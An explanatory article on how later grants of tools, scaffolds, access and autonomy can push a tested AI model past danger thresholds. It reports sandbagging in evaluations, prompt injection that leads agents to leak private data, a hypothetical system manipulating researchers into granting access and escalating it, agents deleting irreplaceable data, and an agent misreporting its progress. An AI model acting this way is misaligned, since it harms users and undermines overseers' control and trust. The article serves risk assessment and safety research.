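# How later grants of tools and access can carry a tested AI model over a danger threshold

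## What does a test before release establish, and what can change afterwards?

Companies that develop large AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release. Testers give the model tasks, along with certain software and permissions, and record how far it gets. After release, the developer, other companies and users can connect the model to more software and give it wider permissions without retraining it. The model may then achieve more than it did in the test. Whether it could become dangerous as a result depends partly on what the test established.

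### Tests, thresholds and the decision to release

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a harmful capability evaluation as a check on whether a model or system has particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. The check concerns what the model can do, which may be far from what it usually does. A chatbot that politely declines to produce harmful text may well produce it once a user finds the right wording. Testers therefore work to bring out the most a model can do, and they call this effort elicitation. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, list some of the methods: careful wording of prompts, automatic search for better prompts, and extra training, which gives a rough upper bound on what prompting alone could achieve.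 (They wrote it at Apollo Research, an organisation that audits AI systems for dangerous capabilities.)

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which severe harm becomes possible, according to a developer, a law or an argument. Many developers set theirs in documents called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies typically make if-then commitments in these documents, promising to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level. They differ in the risks they cover and how they define the levels.

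OpenAI's procedure illustrates how a test result leads to a decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It requires such safeguards for a Critical model during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

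Both levels have had practical effects. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards and wider testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. The rules may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

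So a release does not always mean that the model tested below the threshold. The model may have tested above High, and the company may have judged the safeguards good enough for the planned deployment. Deciding whether a model is below the threshold also takes a lot of judgement, because criteria such as "could amplify existing pathways" are imprecise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

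### The model and what surrounds it

Strictly, a model is a trained network, made up of an architecture and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed until someone trains the model again. A system is the model together with its prompts, supporting software, tools and stored data, though people often call the whole system "the model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

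Lawmakers have not settled the boundary between an AI model and an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and found much ambiguity at the boundary. They propose treating the trained parameters and architecture as the model, and the remaining components, including the interface, as part of the system. The distinction can affect who is held legally responsible. In one case they discuss, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene materials. The court placed the fault with the developer of the system and not with the underlying model, because it found that components of the system had elicited the behaviour.

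Suppose a firm's staff use a model through a chat window. An employee pastes in an error message, the model returns a command that might fix the fault, and the employee decides whether to run it. Some months later, the firm builds the same model into an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment, with little to no human oversight. The firm's agent can run commands in a terminal and has a company login.

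Four things have changed for the model, although its weights are the same. It now has a scaffold, the program that sends the model the state of the task, executes the command it returns, feeds back the result and keeps notes for the next round. (Some writers prefer "harness", which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses for the software that provides the control loop and runs the tools.) It has a tool, the terminal. The login gives it access to whatever files and machines that account can open. It also has some degree of autonomy, meaning how long and how far it may act without a person approving its steps. At first an employee might confirm every command. If the agent does well, the firm might let it work overnight and check the results in the morning.

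Sharkey and colleagues call such things affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. Besides tools, their list includes the number of people a system reaches and the guardrails around it, such as a filter on its outputs or a rule that it must ask a human before it spends money. Removing a guardrail therefore extends a system's affordances, even if nothing is installed. Here, a later grant means any addition of tools, access, autonomy or scaffold after the test, with the weights unchanged.

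### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Whether the model in the chat window can delete the firm's backups depends on what "can" means, and Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three senses.

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could ever get them from where it is.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
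- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could eventually make available to itself from its present position.

Their example of the difference between absolute and contextual capabilities is web browsing. A system may have all the skill it needs to browse the web, but without an internet connection it has only the absolute capability, not the contextual one. For reachable capabilities they use arithmetic. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so the sum lies outside its contextual capabilities. If it can browse the web, it can use an online calculator, so the sum is reachable. Newer models have made the arithmetic example dated, but the logic still holds. The extreme case is a trained system in cold storage, which has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot but can't currently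 do anything.

Reachable capability is the least intuitive of the three and probably the most important for safety. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capabilities are tiny. But if it is skilled enough at manipulation, it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access, which would mean its reachable capabilities were large from the start. The agent with the company login raises a more ordinary version of the problem. If the login opens a folder that contains other passwords, whatever those passwords unlock is also reachable, and the person who granted the login may not have realized this.

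In this scheme, affordances and absolute capabilities vary independently. Giving a system a web browser adds no skill to the network, so its absolute capabilities stay constant while its contextual and reachable capabilities grow. During ordinary training on a fixed body of text, absolute capabilities may rise a great deal even though the system can only output predictions for the next batch of data. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that affordances are a more direct cause of risk than the move from training to deployment, and they want an audit of any proposal to extend a system's affordances.

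Sharkey and colleagues also raise a difficulty for their own scheme. Language models learn from the text in their prompts, so a model that fails at a task may manage it after seeing a few worked examples. If a developer puts the documentation for cyber-offence software into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), the system may show offensive skills that the bare model lacked. A retrieval database (a store of documents that the system searches while it works) can have the same effect, in many designs by copying passages into the prompt. Neither changes the weights, but they hold that both change absolute capability, because prompts and databases are part of the system and a system with a different prompt computes a different function.

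Whether absolute capability stays constant therefore depends partly on how the definitions classify a change. Suppose the documentation sits on a public website. Under the definitions, giving an agent a browser to read it only extends what the agent can reach, while pasting the same pages into the system prompt raises its absolute capability, even though the model reads identical text in both cases. Real tools make the distinction even less clear because they often come with prompts that teach the system how to use them, so installing one changes both the affordances and the system's parameters. The distinction is still useful for thinking about what a test can miss, but it is a poor guide to which changes are harmless.

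### What the result covers

Some notation helps here. Let $m$ be the model, with its weights fixed. Let $A$ be the scaffold and affordances around it, including the prompts and stored data that come with them, so that nothing turns on the bookkeeping. Write $C(m, A)$ for effective capability in some domain such as cyberattack, meaning the most that $m$ can do there when it has $A$. Let $T$ be the danger threshold in that domain. A reassuring test supports the claim

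$$C(m, A_{\text{test}}) < T$$

whereas anyone who relies on the model a year later needs

$$C(m, A_{\text{later}}) < T.$$

The second does not follow from the first.

A test result below the threshold still holds later in one special case, when $A_{\text{later}}$ contains nothing that $A_{\text{test}}$ lacked. $C$ stands for the best the model could do, so extra affordances cannot lower it, since an agent can always leave a tool unused. (A clumsy scaffold can lower measured scores, however.) A model that stayed below the threshold with a terminal and an internet connection is therefore also below it in a plain chat window. When $A_{\text{later}}$ contains everything in $A_{\text{test}}$ and something more, the test gives only a lower bound, $C(m, A_{\text{later}}) \geq C(m, A_{\text{test}})$.

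For a test result to hold under every possible grant, it would have to show that $C(m, A) < T$ for all $A$. That is roughly the claim that the dangerous behaviour lies outside the model's absolute capabilities. As Sharkey and colleagues note, behavioural tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities but cannot conclusively show that it is not. They hope that interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside a network, will one day support claims that a capability is absent, but they describe the field as in its infancy.

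Even the claim about $A_{\text{test}}$ is less certain than the inequality suggests. The observed score may fall short of $C(m, A_{\text{test}})$ because testers missed a better prompt or ran too few attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models in experiments have sometimes performed below their abilities during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging, and that the outcome of adversarial testing varies with the testers, their instructions and the model's access to tools. Tests can also overstate how well a model will perform in practice. The same report finds that systems often do impressively in controlled tests but worse on real tasks, which involve unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. A new tool may therefore add less in practice than expected. A cautious developer can leave a safety margin by requiring a test result well below $T$.

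Meanwhile $A$ keeps changing. Developers routinely update a system's integrations after release and connect it to databases of recent facts. (They also fine-tune, which is a separate problem because it alters the weights and so replaces $m$ with a different model.) One company can use a programming interface to build a customer-service product on another company's model, with its own scaffold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can certify a model as safe at the system level if testers evaluated it only through its direct interface. If a system can obtain new affordances by its own actions, $A$ may also grow without anyone deciding to extend it.

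All this would matter less if people could correct every mistake afterwards, but some arguments about advanced AI hold that at some point a failure would be irreversible, and nobody could learn from it and try again. The first such occasion is the "first critical try". Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) proposes to reduce this problem through adequate evaluations, which would catch a misaligned system (one that tends to act against human intentions) during training or before deployment, and so turn alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. For that to work, developers have to learn something from the test about the system that will later act with real access, and they may not yet know what that access will be.

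## How can an unchanged model cross a danger threshold?

The effect of a later grant depends on what was limiting the model. The model may have lacked a tool, made too many mistakes over a long task, worked in a sealed test environment, or needed a person's approval for each command. It may also have lacked permissions that it could later obtain for itself. A grant that removes one obstacle can leave the others in place, so each route over a threshold can fail for a different reason.

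### A tool supplies a missing step

An online calculator can do a sum that a model gets wrong, and a code interpreter, which runs programs, can do much longer calculations if the model writes them as code. The model only has to call the tool at the right time and use the result correctly. In a cyberattack, the step the model can't do alone might be finding which machines on a network run outdated software, which a scanning program does quickly.

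In theory, a general-purpose computer is an especially powerful tool. Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a single pass through a fixed network performs a bounded amount of computation, whereas the same network with an external memory can in principle compute anything a computer can. (A chat model already gets some of this benefit by using its own earlier text as scratch paper.) They also prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program $p$ and then, if $p$ ever finishes, a dangerous program $q$. Predicting whether the agent runs $q$ requires predicting whether $p$ finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs. With limits on memory and running time, prediction is possible in principle but still intractable in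 the worst case. These results rule out a perfect checking procedure for everything that people might build from a model and a computer, but they don't show how often an ordinary agent with a terminal surprises its testers.

A tool helps only if the model can operate it. Sharkey and colleagues note that a system may need instructions as well as a browser before it can browse effectively. Even a model that can operate a tool may get stuck at a later step. For example, it may use a vulnerability scanner to list weaknesses but be unable to turn any of them into a working attack.

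### A scaffold makes long tasks reliable

Sometimes a model can do every step of a task, but not dependably. Suppose it succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the task has 32 steps, all of which must go right. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability

$$0.9^{32} \approx 0.034,$$

or about 3% of the time. Now add a scaffold that checks each step and, after a failure, tries once more. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Each step therefore succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole task succeeds with probability

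$$0.99^{32} \approx 0.72.$$

The model is no better at any single attempt than it was before.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a general relation between a model's accuracy per step and the length of task it can complete. If each step succeeds independently with constant probability $p$ and the model never corrects itself, the task length $H$ at which it succeeds with probability $s$ satisfies $p^H = s$, so $H = \ln s / \ln p$. For a 50% chance of success, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the task from about 7 steps to about 69. A modest gain per step can therefore bring a system much closer to a threshold that depends on finishing long tasks. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues thought the systems of the time were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, but that slightly more capable ones might manage it.

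The 72% figure assumes that the scaffold notices every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the scaffold notices a failure with probability $d$ and the retry works with probability $r$, each step succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)\,d\,r$. With $p = 0.9$, the results are as follows.

| Failures noticed ($d$) | Retries that work ($r$) | Success per step | 32-step task |
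|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | No retries | 90% | 3% |
| All | 90% | 99% | 72% |
| Half | 90% | 94.5% | 16% |
| All | Half | 95% | 19% |
| Half | Half | 92.5% | 8% |
| All | None | 90% | 3% |

Agents often miss their own failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

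In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Feedback from the environment mattered a great deal. Software agents overlooked their error in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, largely because failing tests exposed the fault. Computer-use agents usually noticed a problem but solved the task only 19% of the time. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled when no error message prompted them.

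A retry can also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Suppose the 90% success rate is an average, and the model always succeeds at nine kinds of step in ten and never at the tenth. Even if a scaffold noticed every failure and retried a thousand times, the model would complete a task with 32 randomly chosen steps only 3% of the time. Measured results fall between this case and fully independent retries. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents on shorter workloads fixed 84.4% of failed goals within three further checks and 87.9% within seven. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, the first figure would imply about 99% within seven. In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again.

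Steps are also not independent. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents made a wrong move 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, therefore treats independent error as a useful null model and not as a confirmed law. Runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

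So an ideal scaffold would achieve 72%, and most real ones probably fall well short. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern of failure under all four harnesses they examined, and attributed the differences to the tasks. But a better checker can help. When they used a small, separately trained model to choose among an agent's finished attempts, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2% without retraining the agent. The dangerous domains to watch here are those with clear feedback, probably including cyberattack, where an agent can test whether a stolen password opens the account.

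### Access turns a skill into real effects

A model may break into a practice server in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. If someone then connects it to a real network, the same commands affect other people's machines, though the model's test score need not change. Wider distribution can have a similar effect. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a system that can explain how to build a biological weapon becomes far more dangerous once anyone can download it.

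Access also makes ordinary mistakes more harmful. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Such a deletion does no harm on a disposable test machine. The benchmark scored the task as solved. Across all the runs, Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of which was necessary for the task and 75% of which were irreversible.

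Retrying also becomes riskier. The calculation for the 32-step task assumes that a failed attempt changes nothing. In a sandbox, the scaffold can ensure this by restoring an earlier state. But Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect outside the sandbox, including payments.

This route fails if the skill doesn't transfer. Real networks have defenders and unfamiliar software, which a practice server may lack. The access may also be too narrow to matter, as when an account can read a database but not change it.

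### Two harmless grants can be dangerous together

Suppose an assistant reads web pages for its user. A stranger can plant instructions in a page, and the assistant may follow them as if its user had written them. Simon Willison, a software developer, named this attack prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that language models cannot reliably tell instructions apart by where they came from.

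Now consider two further grants. If the assistant can read the user's private files but can't send anything out, a planted instruction has no way to deliver them to the attacker. If it can send messages but can't see anything private, it has nothing to leak. With both, the attacker can tell it to find the passwords and post them. Writing $U$ for untrusted content, $R$ for reading private data and $S$ for sending messages out,

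$$\text{leak possible} = U \land R \land S.$$

With $U$ already in place, neither $R$ nor $S$ alone creates a risk of leaks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a broader version of this condition into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the three properties without supervision by a person or another reliable check.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general proof that combining two safe systems can produce an unsafe one. It represents a system as a list of rules of the form "these capabilities together unlock that one". If the only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together unlock a forbidden capability $f$, then a system with either one alone is safe, but a system with both is not. Spera acknowledges that the proof is deliberately simple and that security engineers have known about the phenomenon for decades. He also found such joint dependencies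 in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs that used several tools. These runs involved ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often dangerous combinations occur.

A reviewer who checks tools one at a time will miss these cases, and checking combinations soon becomes laborious, since twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Different people may also grant the tools. Willison warns that AI vendors cannot protect users who themselves combine tools from several sources, because the dangerous combination first exists on the user's machine.

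### Autonomy removes human checks

A person who approves each of an agent's commands can block mistaken or harmful ones. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an advanced agent should have to ask permission before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. If the operator drops those requirements, the agent gains no skill, but its errors take effect without review and a malicious user no longer needs another person to cooperate. The agent can also work much faster because it doesn't have to wait for approval.

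The effect of removing a check depends on how much harm the check was preventing. Suppose an agent issues 5,000 commands a week and one in a thousand would do serious damage. An approver who catches 90% of those lets through about one harmful command every two weeks. Without the approver, five a week would get through.

Many approvers may be much less careful. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison describes an experiment that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic reported that "auto mode", an automated check in its coding agent, would have blocked 89%. In the example above, a human approver with that 13.6% refusal rate would let through 4.3 damaging commands a week, compared with 5 with no approver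 and about 0.55 with the automated check.

So removing human approval may change little, and replacing it with a good automated check may even make the system safer. But the evidence is thin. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and Willison wants more independent confirmation of its security claims. Paid testers with nothing of their own at stake may also approve more readily than engineers working on a live system.

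### A small grant leads to larger ones

The system that has only a terminal to its researchers, in the example from Sharkey and colleagues, might tell them that it needs an internet connection to finish its work. Once online it could look for accounts, money or computing power, and use each of these to get more. Writing $A_0$ for the terminal and $A_{i+1}$ for everything the system can obtain by using $A_i$, the sequence is

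$$A_0 \subset A_1 \subset A_2 \subset \dots$$

and reachable capability is what the model could do at the end of it. Contextual capability rises towards that level stage by stage.

Spera's method can compute such an end point when someone can write down the rules for which capabilities unlock others. It starts with the capabilities the system has, adds whatever those unlock, and repeats until nothing new appears. In his example of a travel-booking system, two starting capabilities eventually unlock all twelve, including a discounted package that requires three separate bookings. Nobody has a complete list of rules for what a skilled manipulator could talk people into, so the method is much harder to apply to the terminal.

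The example also means that testers could themselves make the grant that carries a model over the threshold. Sharkey and colleagues compare dangerous-capability tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists deliberately make an organism more dangerous to study it. For extremely capable systems, they want risk assessments before these tests and certified people to run the tests. They add that highly capable systems are attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves to outside computers. The most capable systems may therefore gain affordances as their capability rises.

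A chain of this kind fails if any step fails. If a system needs five separate concessions and has an even chance of getting each, it gets all five about 3% of the time. A failed attempt may also alert the researchers, who can then shut the system down, so it can't count on another try. Besides being able to gain access, the system must tend to seek it or have a user who tells it to.

### Crossing a threshold or revealing that it was crossed

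New tools or access won't carry a model over a danger threshold if the model still lacks a necessary skill, or if they relieve the wrong bottleneck. Suppose an attack has three stages, which the model completes 2%, 90% and 90% of the time. The whole attack succeeds 1.6% of the time, and tools that made the last two stages perfect would raise this only to 2%. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, doubling the step limit greatly increased the number of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed perfectly, but at least 14% failed for reasons that extra steps couldn't fix.

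The remaining case depends on how the threshold is defined. Suppose a developer sets it at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help. The model fails in a test without a terminal. A year later, a customer gives it one, and it succeeds. If the threshold concerns contextual capability, the condition for being over it is

$$C(m, A_{\text{now}}) \geq T,$$

and the customer's grant carried the model across. If it concerns absolute capability, the condition is

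$$\max_A C(m, A) \geq T.$$

This second condition doesn't depend on the model's current affordances, so no grant can change whether the model meets it. The model was already over the threshold before the test, but the test missed this and the grant revealed it. With a threshold on reachable capability, the model was already over if it could have obtained a terminal by its own actions. Otherwise, it crossed only when the customer provided the terminal.

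The definition affects what people should do next. On the contextual definition, the test may have been accurate, the grant needed review, and removing the terminal puts the system back below the threshold. On the absolute definition, the testers fell short, the model needed stronger safeguards from the start, and every copy counts as dangerous, including those in plain chat windows.

If new documentation in a prompt changes absolute capability, as Sharkey and colleagues hold, then adding it could carry a system across even an absolute threshold. But the maximum above is also taken over prompts, because $A$ includes them, and on that reading the documentation only reveals what the weights could already do.

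An absolute threshold also needs some limit on $A$. Even a weak model can carry out an attack if it is given a program that performs the whole attack at the press of a key. If "any hypothetical affordances" includes that program, almost every model is over the threshold and the label is useless to a developer. A workable definition has to restrict $A$ to tools that someone could plausibly supply, or count only what the model itself contributes. Under the first restriction, a model can still cross a threshold that its developer meant to be absolute if it gets a tool that nobody foresaw.

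## How much have tools and scaffolds raised measured capability?

Testers can measure what a later grant of tools or access adds by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, changing nothing else. Many published comparisons also switch to a newer model or allow more attempts, so part of the gain they report does not come from the scaffold. In comparisons that kept the model's weights fixed, researchers have measured gains ranging from undetectable to about 80 percentage points.

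### Gains in units of training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training run and sorts them into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's reasoning or pass work between copies of it. With solution choice, the system generates many candidate answers and submits the most promising one. Data enhancements supply better material for extra training.

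Five points on a mathematics benchmark and five points on a translation benchmark may mean very different things, so the review converts every gain into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute $F$ scores $p$ without an enhancement and $p^*$ with it. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute $F'$ to score $p^*$, then

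$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{F'}{F}.$$

Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, encourages a model to reason step by step. On school mathematics problems, it improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions learned from the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the gain from prompting is equivalent to using about $540/62 \approx 9$ times as much training compute.

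Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. In its summary under the same title, Epoch AI describes the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute at under 1% of the cost. That figure excludes the added cost of running the system. For some techniques, running costs rose about a hundredfold.

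Much of this evidence does not strictly concern an unchanged model. All three tool enhancements with an estimate involved fine-tuning, including Toolformer, which learned to call a calculator and a search engine, and WebGPT, which learned to browse the web. Data enhancements change the weights by definition. Verification is a borderline case, because it trains a copy of the model to rate candidate answers.

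The three remaining estimates involved no training. Adding solved examples to the prompt was worth more than 26 times the compute on one language benchmark, but only about twice the compute on two others. Chain-of-thought prompting was worth about 9 times the compute on several benchmarks, more than 67 times on one letter-joining task, and less on others. With an agent scaffold called LATS, GPT-3.5 outperformed a GPT-4 given only a basic prompt on programming problems. That gain was worth more than 10 times the compute, but the running cost was about 80 times as high. These figures vary widely around the headline range and are weak evidence for it, and none measures what a new tool adds to a model that has had no practice with it.

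Estimates in this unit have problems too. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. They also note that the largest PaLM had too little training for its size, which makes the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting too high. They found smaller gains with newer models.

Their estimate for LATS on a question-answering benchmark shows how unstable the conversion can be. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points there, with perhaps ten times the training compute, and LATS beat an earlier agent by 39 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, LATS was worth

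$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

times more compute. Had GPT-4 been only 5 points ahead, the same calculation would have given about 60 million. A huge compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues call the figure of 400 very uncertain. For many agent tasks they gave no figure at all, because a bare language model can't attempt them.

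They also could not say how gains from different enhancements combine. If gains of 26, 9 and 10 multiplied, the total would be a factor of more than 2,000, but they suspected that each further enhancement adds less on the same task.

### One model, two harnesses

The most striking recent comparison uses Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Astra is the model whose cyber abilities worried OpenAI in August 2026, and OpenAI released it the next month as GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

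*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both runs used the same set of games, which ARC Prize does not publish in full. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

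The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. Here are the scores at matching settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

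The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less with the Provider Adapter at every effort setting.

An earlier experiment suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest part of that record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest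 in a better score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

(The mechanism might also explain the odd result at the bottom of the Standard column, where no extra reasoning beat a little. A model that can't reason privately may put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps. Nobody seems to have tested this.)

Both settings let the model keep the results of work it had already done, without giving it a new tool or any information about the games. One could therefore describe the gain as the removal of a handicap, especially as OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. ARC Prize has a good reason for the handicap, because it wants to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. But the Provider Adapter score is probably a better guide to what customers' systems will be able to do, since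 any developer using OpenAI's programming interface can switch these settings on.

The effects of a model and a harness are easy to mix up. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports after the launch, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. About 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% therefore came with the new model, and the other 37 came with a different harness and effort setting.

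A software project has since claimed an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score with the model's 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands was promoting the harness it tested, and the two scores may come from different games, so the result needs an independent check.

Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter also leave almost no room for a better scaffold to improve them, since they lie between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. In a third harness, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, and it wrote maze solvers, search programs and small software libraries for particular games. Those tools might help a great deal on harder problems, but this test can't show whether they would, because Astra already passes it.

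### Hacking exercises

Cybersecurity tests often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant must find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, a group that studies hazardous AI capabilities, reported a 95% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of these challenges on which Google DeepMind had earlier reported 29%. They argued that earlier testers had missed much of what models could do.

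The headline comparison is between different models, tested on slightly different selections of tasks. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, while the Palisade team used GPT-4o with a second OpenAI model to make plans. The Palisade paper also has a cleaner comparison, which uses GPT-4o alone in both scaffolds. GPT-4o solved 43 of 85 tasks (51%) in the original scaffold with ten attempts at each. In the improved scaffold it solved 79 (93%) with only five attempts at each, so extra attempts can't explain the rise.

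The improved scaffold gave the model more turns, a fuller record of what it had done, extra software and a prompt to reason before acting. Turtayev and colleagues removed some of these components one at a time from their best system, which solved 81 tasks. Without the extra software, it solved 78. The largest drop, to 73, came when they removed a feature that made the model issue commands in a format the harness could read. Much of the apparent gain in hacking ability may therefore come from fixing formatting errors. Each component probably contributes more than these drops suggest, because the remaining components can partly compensate for its removal.

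The researchers also suspected that the models had seen some of the answers in training. An agent told to submit answers without solving the tasks still got nine right, seven of them in one or two turns, though some of those tasks may have been easy. Memorised answers would have raised GPT-4o's score in both scaffolds, so they cast more doubt on the 93% than on the difference between the two scores.

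The Palisade team was following an example from Google's Project Zero security team. In Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand (2024) set out to have language models reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher. Turtayev and colleagues report that Naptime raised scores in two categories of Meta's test suite, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%. They credit the agent's design but don't name the models behind each score, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

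Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked instead how far an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent. They tested an agent built on an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 of the InterCode-CTF tasks. Its initial success rate in a single attempt was 58%. Using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, they raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, or about eight more tasks out of 36.

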